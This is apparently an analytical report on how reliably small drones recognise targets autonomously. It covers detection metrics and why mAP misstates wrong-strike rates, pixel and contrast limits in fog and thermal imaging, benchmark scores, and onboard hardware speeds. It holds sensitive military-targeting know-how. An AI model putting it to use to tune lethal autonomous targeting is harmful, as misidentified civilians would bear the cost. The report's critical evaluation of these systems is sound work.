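# How reliably small drones recognise targets on their own in cluttered and contested environments

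## What onboard target recognition does and how its errors are counted

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as tank, truck or soldier. On a small drone, the sensor is usually a cheap daylight or thermal camera. The software runs on board, so it keeps working when jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot. Armies want it for that reason, and because people tire of watching video. How far anyone should trust it depends on how often it is right, which is hard to tell from the figures developers usually publish.

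Automatic target recognition is much older than drones. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), which describes a Lockheed Martin system, traces it to the search for enemy aircraft in radar data during the Second World War. In *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) cover work on synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into a picture of the ground. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, researchers modelled how bare ground, trees and sea reflect radar. They built detectors that adjusted their threshold to the local background to keep the false alarm rate constant. In 1993 Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, proposed a three-stage system. The first stage quickly discards empty ground, the second separates targets from natural look-alikes, and the third assigns the class. For the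 next two decades, engineers designed by hand the features that distinguish one vehicle from another. In the 2010s neural networks began to learn those features from the images themselves. Accuracy on the field's standard set of vehicle images is now close to its maximum, but Zhou and colleagues report that models still perform worse when the viewing angle or the vehicle's configuration changes.

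### From picture to track

Software on a modern drone resizes each camera frame, often to 640 by 640 pixels, and passes it to a single compact network. The network proposes boxes at thousands of positions across the picture and scores each box for every class. The YOLO family of detectors is typical, and *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes its newest published version. One form of that version's output stage makes 8,400 proposals per picture, most of them empty ground or repeats of the same object, and a clean-up step deletes the overlapping repeats. The other form learns during training to give one box per object and returns at most 300 boxes per picture.

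The detector's final output is a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score may differ from the actual probability that the detection is correct, and the detector can give a high score to an object of a kind absent from its training pictures. Only boxes that score above a set threshold count as reports. A tracker then links the reports from frame to frame, so that the drone follows one moving truck instead of detecting a new one in every frame.

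All of this has to run on hardware that a cheap drone can lift and power. In *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026), the researchers trained their models on a server drawing 600 to 1,500 watts before moving them to small boards. NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit*, a board of this sort, draws 7 to 25 watts and costs $399. Even that is expensive for a drone designed to explode on its target. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based largely on interviews with makers and officials, puts the price of one Ukrainian guidance module, including its camera, at about $50 to $100.

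So developers use very small models. YOLO11n, a "nano" detector, has 2.6 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The somewhat modified detector in *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) processed 24.3 frames a second on an Orin Nano board at 11.4 watts. A drone flying at 30 km/h covers about a third of a metre between such frames, so the main worry is accuracy rather than speed. *MITE-Net* (2026), on search-and-rescue drones, warns that networks shrunk below a million parameters cannot both suppress the background and pick out tiny targets, so they miss too many targets.

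### Marking, lock-on and autonomous engagement

News reports tend to group three uses of this software together as "AI drones", but different errors matter for each.

Sometimes the software only marks objects for a person to check. VEZHA, the Ukrainian defence ministry's system for live drone video, uses models to help decide which of many streams deserve attention, while people still do most of the classifying and logging. If the software misses an object, the operator may never look at that part of the picture. False alarms distract operators, and enough of them will lead operators to ignore the marks. A person still looks before anyone shoots, but the value of that check depends on how long the operator has and how good the picture is.

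In lock-on, the pilot chooses an object and the software tracks it. With the VGI-9, which drone makers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems, the pilot flies to the area, finds and confirms the target on the video, and switches on the lock. The drone then flies the final approach by itself, though the pilot can adjust its course if the link still works. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) explains that "machine vision" on Russian and Ukrainian drones generally meant this kind of lock-on, with no ability to tell targets apart independently.

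A lock-on system needs no class label, so recall and precision are of little use for assessing it. The relevant measure is whether the tracker stays on the object. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The pilot can also pick the wrong object, such as a civilian lorry. The system then keeps the drone aimed at it, and nobody can call the drone off once jamming has cut the link.

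US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Institute for the Study of War relayed a report of one Russian drone in test use that fits this definition, but evidence on fielded systems is thin. With such a weapon, every false alarm above the threshold could lead to an attack on something that is not a target. So can a wrong label, such as when a farm lorry is classified as a military truck. A miss usually just wastes a flight, but it is serious when the missed object is a bystander whose presence should have stopped the attack.

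### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

To count errors, testers need pictures on which people have already drawn the correct boxes. A detector's box almost never matches the human one exactly, so testers measure their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. Two boxes of equal size score 0.5, the usual pass mark, when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

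Error counts also depend on the rule for matching a detector's boxes to human-drawn ones. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection*, Asad, Gautam and colleagues (2026) took each detector's boxes in order of confidence and paired each with the best-matching human-drawn box not already paired. A second box on the same apple therefore counted as a false alarm, and any apple left unpaired counted as a miss.

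Suppose a test contains 100 enemy vehicles. The detector finds 85 of them, misses 15, and wrongly reports 20 other objects as enemy vehicles. Recall is the share of real targets found, 85 out of 100, or 85%. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, 85 out of 105, or 81%. Recall is used to estimate how many enemy vehicles will go undetected, but precision matters more to anyone whose property could be mistaken for one, because 19% of the reports were wrong.

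A detector searches whole scenes, and nobody can count all the places where it rightly drew no box. Its false alarms therefore can't be reported as a share of non-targets, as they can for a program that sorts ready-cut pictures. Testers instead divide them by a quantity such as the number of frames or the area searched. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists false alarms per frame and false-alarm area per million pixels. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a US Navy research competition on finding unexploded munitions, where the organisers counted false alarms per area of runway searched.

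These choices can make the same performance look good or bad. For example, one false alarm per thousand frames, which sounds low, would be about 1.4 a minute at 24 frames a second if the frames were independent. They aren't, because the same rock tends to fool a detector for many frames in a row or not at all, and readers can't tell which happened from a per-frame figure alone.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table below shows the same example at three threshold settings. The middle row repeats the counts above, and the other two rows are invented to show the usual pattern.

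| Threshold | Found | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 5 | 70% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 20 | 85% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 94 | 6 | 80 | 94% | 54% |

*Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) shows the trade-off between missed objects and false detections in tests on real street scenes. When the researchers lowered the score threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, one detector found pedestrians it had missed before, but it also made new errors, including a false pedestrian with a score of 0.57 and a car labelled as a truck. The 0.8 threshold had also let through a false pedestrian, which scored 0.89.

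No single threshold suits all detectors. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) found that the threshold needed to detect every foreground pedestrian varied greatly, even between training runs of the same design. Some detectors missed foreground pedestrians even at a threshold of 0.01.

### Why a single mAP figure does not give a rate of wrong strikes

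Most papers report mean average precision (mAP) as their main result. It does not depend on a chosen confidence threshold, so it is a sensible way to compare detectors before anyone has decided how to use them. *TIDE* (2020) sets out the calculation. For each class, testers pool the detections from all pictures, sort them by confidence, and work down the list, recording precision and recall after each entry. The area under the resulting curve is the average precision for that class, and the mean over all classes is the mAP. A stricter version repeats this at ten overlap requirements from 0.50 to 0.95 and averages the results.

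A drone in flight, however, runs at one confidence threshold. Software from Ultralytics, the company behind recent YOLO models, by default counts detections with confidence as low as 0.001 when it computes mAP. According to its documentation, a threshold such as 0.25 is closer to the output a user would get but can lower the score. The software also reports precision and recall at the threshold that gives the best F1 score, which weights the two equally. That weighting is hard to justify for a weapon, because missing a tank and striking a tractor have different consequences.

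Another problem is that the area under the curve depends only on the order of the detections when ranked by confidence. *Beyond mAP* (2022) gives an example with ten real objects and ten detections, one of them false. If the false detection has the highest confidence, the average precision is 0.81. If it has the lowest, the average precision is 0.90, the same as if the false detection were absent. Adding a thousand more false alarms at the bottom of the list would still leave it at 0.90, because they don't increase recall and so don't change the area.

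Real detectors with almost the same mAP can differ widely in how many false alarms they raise. Asad and colleagues tested two that scored 0.950 and 0.951 at an overlap of 0.5. At a confidence threshold of 0.05, each found 96 or 97% of the 1,511 apples in the test pictures, but one raised 745 false alarms and the other 5,061, which gives precisions of 66% and 22%. That threshold is very low, and a higher one would narrow the gap, but the gap could not have been predicted from the two mAP figures. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) presents three sets of detections that have the same average precision but quite different faults, so the score alone gives neither the rate of false alarms nor the rate of misses.

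Tests on military images also show mAP ranking detectors differently from precision and recall. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, trained one small detector on four altered versions of 1,700 drone images of soldiers, tanks, artillery and similar targets. The version with light artificial fog and blur came second on mAP, at 0.694, but had the worst precision (62%) and the worst recall (56%). The greyscale version came last on mAP, at 0.603, with a precision of 73% and a recall of 67%. On these figures, a buyer choosing between the two by mAP alone would pick the one with more false alarms and more missed targets. A reversal that large is odd for versions of the same images, and the tables may contain an error.

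mAP differs from the rate of wrong strikes in two more ways. It gives each class equal weight, so a confusion that could kill civilians counts no more than a harmless one. It also depends on the mix of objects in the test pictures, where targets are common. The same detector's precision can be far lower over real ground, where targets may be rare.

### Clutter, domain shift and the evidence available

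Real ground also contains more clutter, meaning background objects and textures that resemble targets or hide them, such as wrecks, rubble, sheds and tree shadows. Clutter can cause both false alarms and missed targets, so a test on clean backgrounds will overstate a detector's accuracy. A related problem is domain shift, which is any difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes in use, such as a new season, a different camera or a repainted vehicle.

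Domain shift also undermines the threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained a detector on one collection of road scenes and tested it on another. They tuned its thresholds on images similar to the training set, which guaranteed nothing about the miss rate in the new conditions, and most of its errors on the new images were missed objects. Misses are usually less dangerous to bystanders than false alarms, but the experiment used ordinary traffic scenes without decoys, so it doesn't show that misses would also predominate where an adversary is trying to fool the detector.

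There are six kinds of evidence on small drones, and none directly measures the rate of wrong strikes. Calculations from optics and heat set a ceiling on what any software could recognise. Benchmarks compare detectors on fixed sets of pictures. Controlled experiments change one thing, such as fog or a camouflage net, and measure how much performance drops. Studies of training data show which objects and conditions a model could have learned. Field reports cover drones in real use, but their figures tend to combine several things. CSIS, for example, gives a success rate of 70 to 80% for drones with autonomous navigation, which reflects recognition, flying and resistance to jamming together. Examinations of individual strikes can establish what a drone hit, but not how many other drones hit the right target.

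## What optics and heat allow a small camera to see

Recognition software can only work with the light or heat that reaches the sensor. Knowing the camera, the distance and the weather is enough to estimate how much that is. A real drone will do somewhat worse than the estimate because of its cheap lens and vibrating frame.

### Pixels on target

When a camera points straight down, the width of ground that one pixel covers is

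2R × tan(φ/2) ÷ N

where R is the distance to the ground, φ is the lens's angle of view and N is the number of pixels across the picture. A camera 1,280 pixels wide with a 90-degree lens, 500 m up, takes in a strip 1,000 m wide, so each pixel covers 0.78 m. A vehicle 7 m long and 3 m wide spans about 9 pixels by 4. A person seen from above is about half a metre across, which is less than one pixel. The sensor averages everything inside a pixel, so at best the person supplies about 40% of that pixel's light and the ground supplies the rest.

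Looking sideways shows more of a person than looking straight down, but each pixel covers more ground. A standing adult would be about two pixels tall at that distance. *A Survey and Comparison of Various Optical Performance Metrics* (Burgener, 2021) corrects for the viewing angle by dividing the ground distance per pixel by the cosine of the camera's angle from the vertical, which doubles that distance at 60 degrees.

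The detector often gets less detail than the camera records. If the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels across, the vehicle is only 4 or 5 pixels long. Cutting the frame into overlapping tiles avoids the shrinking, but the network has to run once per tile.

*Small Object Detection* (2025) explains that in ordinary computer vision, an object counts as small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in all. The vehicle above covers about 34 pixels in total. *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same geometry to calculate the picture size needed at a given altitude. By its formula, the drone would have to come down to about 90 m before the vehicle filled 1,024 pixels.

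A longer lens helps by reducing the ground distance per pixel, which is also the spacing of the sensor's pixels divided by the focal length, times the distance to the target. Zhang, Martino and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Human Performance on Target Localization*, used a small thermal camera with 640 by 512 pixels spaced 12 micrometres apart, behind an 18 mm lens. They mounted it on a Jeep, but a small drone can carry this kind of camera. At 500 m each pixel covers 0.33 m, so the vehicle spans 21 pixels by 9 and the person one or two. But the picture is only about 210 m wide at that distance instead of 1,000 m, so the drone must search for longer or already know where to look.

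### Johnson's criteria

The usual answer to how many pixels a camera needs on a target goes back to John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army and published his results in 1958. Johnson moved a target away until an observer could only just perform a task, such as telling a tank from a jeep. He then put a chart of black and white bars in the view and made the bars finer until the observer could only just separate them. His measure was the number of these just-visible cycles, each made of one black bar and one white bar, that fitted across the target's smallest dimension.

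To succeed half the time, observers needed 1.0 cycle across the target to detect an object of military interest, 1.4 to tell which way it was pointing, 4.0 to recognise its class (tank or jeep) and 6.4 to identify the type within the class. These figures are approximate, and *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) lists margins of 0.8 cycles either way for recognition and 1.5 for identification. A digital camera needs at least two pixels per cycle, so detection requires about 2 pixels across the target, recognition 8 and identification 13.

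In 1975 the US Army's Night Vision Laboratory turned these thresholds into a curve. If N is the number of cycles across the target and N50 the number needed for a 50% chance, the probability of success is

P = (N/N50)^E ÷ (1 + (N/N50)^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7 × (N/N50)

Later models use the square root of the target's visible area instead of its smallest dimension. They also lower the thresholds to 0.75 cycles for detection, 3 for recognition and 6 for identification, and make the curve less steep. The table below applies both versions to the 7 m by 3 m vehicle at 500 m, assuming perfect optics and plenty of contrast.

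| Task | Wide daylight camera, original criteria | Wide daylight camera, revised criteria | Thermal camera, original criteria | Thermal camera, revised criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 93% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Recognition | 10% | 49% | 60% | 89% |
| Identification | 3% | 20% | 25% | 57% |

The two versions give very different figures for recognition with the wide camera, partly because the vehicle is long and narrow. They are therefore rules of thumb, and a single figure for "recognition range" is suspect without the version used to calculate it. But with the wide camera, both versions give more than 90% for detection and less than 50% for recognition. At that distance, most people would notice a vehicle but often couldn't tell whether it was an armoured carrier or a lorry.

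Johnson's experiments also left out clutter. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Schmieder and Weathersby in which detection took 0.5 cycles in plain scenes and 2.5 in cluttered ones. Natural backgrounds aren't always the hard ones, though. In a 1970 experiment, observers picked out vehicles more often against foliage than against sand, apparently because the contrast was better. In a 2001 study of aircraft, the share of correct identifications varied by as much as 60% with viewing angle. A 1998 compilation shows how much such factors can change the threshold, with the number of cycles needed for detection ranging from 0.72 to 11.7 across eight tests with visible-light images.

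According to Burgener, engineers have largely moved on from Johnson's criteria because the criteria assume that a lack of fine detail is the first thing to limit what an observer can recognise. That was true of early equipment, but modern sensors have so many pixels that noise and low contrast often become the limit sooner. The US Army's current measure, the Targeting Task Performance metric, therefore adds up how far the target's contrast exceeds what the eye needs, over every level of detail the system can show. This requires much more information about the scene, so people still use Johnson's numbers for quick estimates.

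### Contrast through fog

Fog weakens the light coming from an object and adds scattered daylight of its own, known as airlight. Both effects reduce contrast, meaning the difference in brightness between an object and its background divided by the brightness of the background. In 1924 Harald Koschmieder worked out how fast it falls:

C = C0 × exp(−bR)

Here C0 is the contrast at close range, C is the contrast at distance R, and b, the extinction coefficient, measures how strongly the air scatters and absorbs light.

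Weather stations report visibility instead of b, and converting one to the other depends on the lowest contrast an observer is assumed to see. Koschmieder chose 2%, which gives b = 3.9/V for a visibility V. The World Meteorological Organization's *Measurement of Visibility* uses 5%, which gives b = 3/V. A 1979 study from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography found that 5% fitted reported visibilities well.

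When visibility is 1 km, a target 500 m away keeps 14% of its contrast under Koschmieder's threshold and 22% under the 5% threshold. At 14%, a vehicle that differs from a mid-grey background by 20% on a clear day would differ by less than 3%, which is three or four steps on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image. Software can stretch the contrast again, but it amplifies the sensor's noise by the same factor.

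Even 14% may be too high for a drone, because Koschmieder's law assumes an object seen against the horizon sky, with even light along the whole path. A drone usually looks down at ground that is darker than sunlit fog, so the airlight brightens both the target and the background and lowers the contrast further. If the fog is twice as bright as the ground, the 14% falls to about 8%.

Lee and Shang (2016), in *Visibility*, raise the more basic objection that the model works only when an ordinary-sized object is visible from tens of kilometres away. They say that at hundreds of metres it fails for objects that look much larger than the finest detail the eye can resolve. In fog, a drone sees its targets from hundreds of metres away, but a vehicle a few pixels wide is not much larger than the finest detail the camera can resolve. The percentages are best read as rough estimates of the effect.

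### Thermal contrast and crossover

A thermal camera needs no daylight because it detects the infrared radiation that every surface emits. The total emitted rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so at 15 °C one extra degree adds about 1.4%. The camera also picks up infrared that the surface reflects from the sky, the ground and nearby buildings, and it can't distinguish this from what the surface emits. Bare metal emits weakly and reflects well, so a metal roof under a clear, cold sky can look colder than it is.

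Engineers therefore work with the apparent temperature difference, which is the temperature difference between two perfectly emitting surfaces that would produce the same difference in signal. It shrinks as the distance through air grows, and also when the target covers too few pixels. With the thermal camera described above, a person seen from 1 km overhead fills just over half a pixel, so a real difference of 5 °C would look like less than 3 °C.

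A good thermal camera can register differences of a few hundredths of a degree, but a target that differs from its background by 3 °C can still be hard to pick out, because stones, bushes and bare patches of soil can differ from each other by as much. Researchers use the signal-to-clutter ratio to compare the target's signal with the variation around it. According to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection*, they class a target as dim when this ratio is below 3, and algorithms struggle to detect such targets.

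*Prediction of thermal crossover based on imaging measurements over the diurnal cycle* (Retief, Willers and Wheeler, 2003) defines thermal crossover as the point where two different objects have indistinguishable infrared signatures. It happens because materials warm and cool at different speeds. Sunlight of 500 watts per square metre would heat a 5 mm steel plate by about 1.6 °C a minute if no heat escaped, while the same heat spread through 10 cm of damp soil would warm it by about 0.1 °C a minute. Steel that is colder than the ground at dawn will therefore become warmer than the ground in the morning and colder again in the evening. Each time their temperatures cross, the contrast disappears for a while and then returns with its sign reversed.

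This occurs at different times for different pairs of materials, so "dawn and dusk" is only a rough guide. In *The Relation Between Isolated Tree Brightness Temperature and Grass Background Brightness Temperature*, Krusinger found that evergreen trees and grass matched in the early morning, at times that shifted with the season. According to the manual for a FLIR security camera, contrast is low just before dawn but high just after sunset, when objects are still giving off the day's heat. For a person on asphalt, the difficult time comes later in the evening. A hot car park cools after sunset until it is close to an intruder's body temperature, according to Security Magazine.

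Strong sun produces large temperature differences, but it heats the background as well as the target. *Environmental Sensitivity of Thermal Intrusion Detection*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, reports that solar heating can exceed the thermal radiation from people by a factor of 100. Cloud and rain reduce these differences by bringing surfaces closer to air temperature. CRREL, the US Army's cold-regions laboratory, found that midwinter snow made a steadier thermal background than summer grass or a mixture of grass, thatch and soil.

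Gurton and Felton (2008), in *Calibrated Mid-wave Infrared (IR) (MidIR) and Long-wave IR (LWIR) Stokes*, recorded some of these changes in a Maryland car park in November 2007. They took infrared images of parked trucks, a wooden crate and other objects about every half hour, day and night. From 7 to 9 November, the long-wave radiation from the side of a truck averaged 13.0 watts per square metre and ranged from 10.7 to 25.0. The crate averaged 12.7 and ranged from 10.9 to 16.3. The truck had both the highest and the lowest reading, so it must have been brighter than the crate at some times and no brighter, perhaps slightly darker, at others. During a rainier period a few days later, the standard deviation of the truck's readings fell from 2.6 to 1.2, but that period was also shorter and more humid, so rain may not explain the whole drop.

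A running engine adds heat that doesn't depend on the sun, so the bonnet and exhaust can stay bright through a thermal crossover while the rest of the vehicle blends into the ground. This helps detection more than recognition, since a hot patch without an outline could belong to a tank, a tractor or a generator.

Predicting crossover for a particular place takes a lot of preparation. Retief and colleagues filmed a fixed scene for a full day and night, fitted a heat model to the images, and calculated how the scene would look in other weather. A drone arriving over unfamiliar ground has no such recording to fit a model to.

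### Infrared through smoke, fog and humid air

Small thermal cameras mostly work in the long-wave infrared band, at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres, compared with around half a micrometre for visible light. They have a reputation for seeing through smoke because a particle much smaller than the wavelength scatters very little. Many particles in haze and wood smoke are well under a micrometre across, so they scatter visible light strongly but let most long-wave infrared through.

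Fog droplets range from about a micrometre to several tens of micrometres. Thin fog with small droplets can still be fairly clear in the infrared. Droplets of 10 micrometres or more scatter infrared well too, and water absorbs it, so dense fog can block the view of both visible-light and infrared cameras. Infrared can also pass through some smoke, but thick smoke can absorb it, and armies have smokes made to block it.

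A visibility report is therefore a poor guide to thermal performance. At 1 km visibility, b is 3 per kilometre for visible light. If the infrared coefficient is the same, 22% of the thermal contrast remains after 500 m. If it is a tenth as large, as it might be with very fine particles, 86% remains. Sjaardema and colleagues complain that experimenters tend to write "heavy fog" when they should give the number and size of the particles. They also describe a 1991 simulation by Rotman, Gordon and Kowalczyk, in which observers were more likely to detect a tank through smoke of varying density than through constant smoke. Using an average density can therefore overstate how well a smoke screen hides a target.

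Clear air can also be a problem, because water vapour absorbs long-wave infrared. Zhang and colleagues estimated that only 23% of it got through each kilometre of hot, humid Florida air, compared with the usual 75 to 95% in good weather. At that rate, a little under half would get through 500 m. They obtained the figure by fitting a model to the contrast in their images, using an assumed target temperature, so it is less certain than a direct measurement. It roughly agrees with a standard atmospheric model, which gives 31% at full humidity.

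### From human observers to neural networks

Johnson's thresholds describe people looking at a display, and a neural network may need more or fewer pixels. If a military truck and a civilian lorry produce the same pixel values, no software can tell them apart from the image alone, and any correct answer comes from context or luck. A tracker can gain some detail by combining several frames, since the target falls on the pixels slightly differently each time. This works only if the frames line up well and the target looks the same throughout.

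Within that limit, some networks use pixels extremely well. *Comparing pattern sensitivity of a convolutional neural network with an ideal observer* (2019) compared a network's ability to find known patterns in noise with the best performance mathematically possible. The network matched the optimum for faces and several regular patterns, but not for every kind of pattern. However, finding a pattern whose exact form is known is far easier than recognising a muddy vehicle from an unfamiliar angle. Parde, Zhao and Tong, in *Better Models Through Worse Images*, note that people cope remarkably well with blur and noise, while networks often fail on degraded pictures unless their training prepares them for it.

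*From Pixels to Planes* (2024) concluded that the detector YOLOv8s needed images with no more than 0.86 m of ground per pixel to find smaller aircraft effectively. At that resolution, an aircraft 10 m long would span about 12 pixels. This threshold was shown only for the network, aircraft and images in the study, which did not test how lighting or weather would change it.

Zhang and colleagues compared people and a network more directly, using thermal images of radio towers and similar structures. Eleven people searched 150 images, about half of them thermal and the rest near-infrared.

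The paper gives only the total, so the even split is an assumption. A model the researchers fitted to the answers put the human detection rate in thermal images at 50% at 1.37 km. They had earlier trained a YOLOv4 detector on 264 thermal images, and it appeared to do better than people on unobstructed towers beyond about 1.1 km. But the comparison left out false alarms and plotted the detector's average confidence score against the human success rate, which is a different quantity. In footage from a moving vehicle, the detector missed 49 of 157 towers, and most of the missed towers had trees or power cables in front of or behind them.

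## Benchmark tests of compact detectors on small, distant objects

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well detectors work with so few pixels. Laboratories train their detectors on one part of the same collection of labelled photographs and test them on another, so their scores are roughly comparable.

### VisDrone and AI-TOD

VisDrone is the usual benchmark for drone cameras. Drones took its pictures over Chinese cities from various heights, some looking straight down and others at a slant. The ten classes cover street traffic, including pedestrians, bicycles, cars, vans, trucks and buses. *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection* (2026) lists 6,471 training pictures, 548 for validation (checking a model during development) and 3,190 for testing. The average picture contains about 41 objects, but some contain far more. Islam (2026),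 in *Variable-Granularity Tokenization for High-Resolution Object Detection*, shows a frame with 317 labelled objects, 280 of them smaller than 32 by 32 pixels.

AI-TOD is a collection of satellite and aerial photographs, most taken from directly overhead. Its eight classes include vehicles, ships, people and storage tanks. The second version has 28,036 pictures and 752,745 labelled objects. According to *D³R-DETR* (2026), the average object is 12.7 pixels across, with a standard deviation of 5.6. About 86% are under 16 pixels, and none is over 64. Under the revised Johnson criteria, 12 pixels give a human observer an even chance of identifying a vehicle if the contrast is good, so many of these objects would be hard for people to identify too.

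### The best scores, and the speeds that small computers reach

Islam's detector, from August 2026, has the best results on both collections. Its strict mAP, which averages over ten overlap requirements, was 0.484 on VisDrone's validation pictures, where the best earlier published score was 0.423. It scored 0.373 on AI-TOD's second version, against 0.357 for an earlier model eight times its size. Its score for objects of 2 to 8 pixels was only 0.195. The detector has 376 million parameters, about 145 times as many as YOLO11n, and it processes VisDrone pictures at 2,048 by 1,152 pixels instead of the usual 640 by 640.

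Lighter detectors do worse. *HGSQ* (Zeng, 2026) describes one that reached an mAP of 0.548 on VisDrone at an overlap threshold of 0.5. It processed 96 images a second on an RTX 4070, a desktop graphics card that is far too heavy and uses far too much power for a small drone. YOLOv8s, an ordinary small detector with 11.1 million parameters, scored 0.430 on the same measure. On the strict score for small objects, Zeng's detector reached 0.256 and YOLOv8s reached 0.146. Zeng took the YOLOv8s figures from earlier publications, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

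Both designs score far higher on NWPU VHR-10, a benchmark of high-resolution aerial photographs, where Zeng's scores 0.951 and YOLOv8s scores 0.918. A seller could therefore truthfully quote either 92% or 43% for YOLOv8s, depending on the benchmark.

A detector's speed on a drone's own computer depends heavily on how many pixels it processes. *SDG-Track* (2025), a paper on following distant drones with a camera, timed the five sizes of YOLO11 on a Jetson Orin Nano. The table gives their speeds in frames per second.

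| Detector | 640 × 640 input | 1,920 × 1,080 input |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n (nano) | 120.6 | 23.8 |
| YOLO11s (small) | 99.9 | 15.5 |
| YOLO11m (medium) | 61.4 | 8.6 |
| YOLO11l (large) | 49.2 | 6.7 |
| YOLO11x (extra large) | 29.1 | out of memory |

The larger input has 5.1 times as many pixels, and it slowed the nano model by the same factor and the bigger models by more. Even so, the researchers chose the large model, which ran at 6.7 frames per second, because the nano model couldn't reliably tell tiny drones from the background.

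Published speeds vary widely for the same model and board. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* reports 37.3 frames per second for YOLO11n on an Orin Nano, less than a third of the speed in the table. Different power settings, number formats or timing methods could explain the gap, so buyers should be wary of comparing speeds across papers.

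A complete system also has to decode video, track objects and send results. *Semantics First, Pixels Later* (2026), on drones that report events over weak radio links, found that its system could process only 4.3 frames a second on an Orin Nano. At 30 km/h, a drone flies almost 2 m between such frames. The researchers estimated the effect by giving the same software every seventh frame of a 30-frame-a-second video. It found 28% of the events, down from 69% with every frame. Overall accuracy, which also counts cases where the system correctly reports nothing, fell much less, from 74% to about 68%. At 5 frames a second, the system got more of those cases right than at full speed, probably because it reported less.

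### Why small objects disappear

After the software shrinks the frame, the network reduces it further to a series of coarser grids. Each cell in a coarser grid summarises a larger patch of the picture, which helps the network use information from whole objects and their surroundings but blurs fine detail. A typical detector makes its predictions from grids whose cells are 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. An object 8 pixels square can fill one cell of the finest grid, but it covers at most a quarter of a cell in the next grid and a sixteenth in the coarsest, and background fills the rest.

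Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LiG-DETR*, examined these grids in RF-DETR, a recent detector. With 16-pixel cells, the responses to small objects were sparse and coarse. The researchers also produced a grid with 8-pixel cells from the same processed picture, but they argue that the finer grid can't fully restore detail lost in earlier layers.

Scoring by overlap also makes small objects seem harder to detect, because the same error in pixels lowers the score more for a small box than for a large one. If the correct box is 8 by 8 pixels and the detector draws a box of the same size 2 pixels too far right and 2 too low, the boxes share 6 × 6 = 36 pixels. Together they cover 64 + 64 − 36 = 92 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 36/92, or 0.39. This is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the detection counts as a false alarm and the object as missed. The same error on a box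 of 64 by 64 pixels gives an IoU of 0.88.

An error of one pixel in each direction gives the small box an IoU of 49/79, or 0.62. That passes the 0.5 threshold but meets only three of the ten thresholds in the strict mAP. People who label such objects can easily be off by a pixel, so even a perfect detector would not get a full score. *Noise-Robust Tiny Object Localization with Flows* (2026) describes a training method that allows for inaccurate boxes. The method raised one detector's mAP on the original AI-TOD by 0.012, to 0.244.

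Box placement can strongly affect a detector's score. In *UAV-DETR*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve detectors on pictures of flying drones, in which the drones were often tiny. DETR, an older design, scored 0.83 at an overlap of 0.5 but 0.16 at 0.75, because many of its boxes fitted loosely around the right object. When the researchers changed how another detector's training penalised misplaced boxes, its strict mAP rose from 0.560 to 0.580. Recall rose by only half a percentage point and precision fell slightly, so most of the gain came from better-placed boxes.

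Exact box placement matters less on a drone, since a box 2 pixels off still marks the right vehicle. A low strict mAP on tiny objects therefore partly reflects a level of precision that many uses don't need. Imprecise boxes don't fully explain the low scores, though, because YOLOv8s reaches only 0.43 mAP on VisDrone even at the easier overlap threshold of 0.5.

### Finer grids and tiles

The simplest remedy inside the network is to add a grid with 4-pixel cells, called a P2 layer. *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search* (2026) tested this on YOLOX-Nano, one of the smallest detectors in use. Over three training runs, the average score for small objects on VisDrone rose by 31% in relative terms, which would take a score of 0.10 to 0.13. YOLOv5n and YOLOv8n, which have two to three times as many parameters, still had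 higher overall scores.

For a 640-pixel picture, the new grid has 25,600 cells, while the three usual grids have 8,400 combined. LAF-YOLOv10, which uses such a grid, took 41.2 milliseconds per picture on the Orin Nano, compared with 31.2 for the plain YOLOv10n, mainly because moving the large grid in and out of memory is slow. But it scored 2.9 points higher than YOLO11n at an overlap of 0.5.

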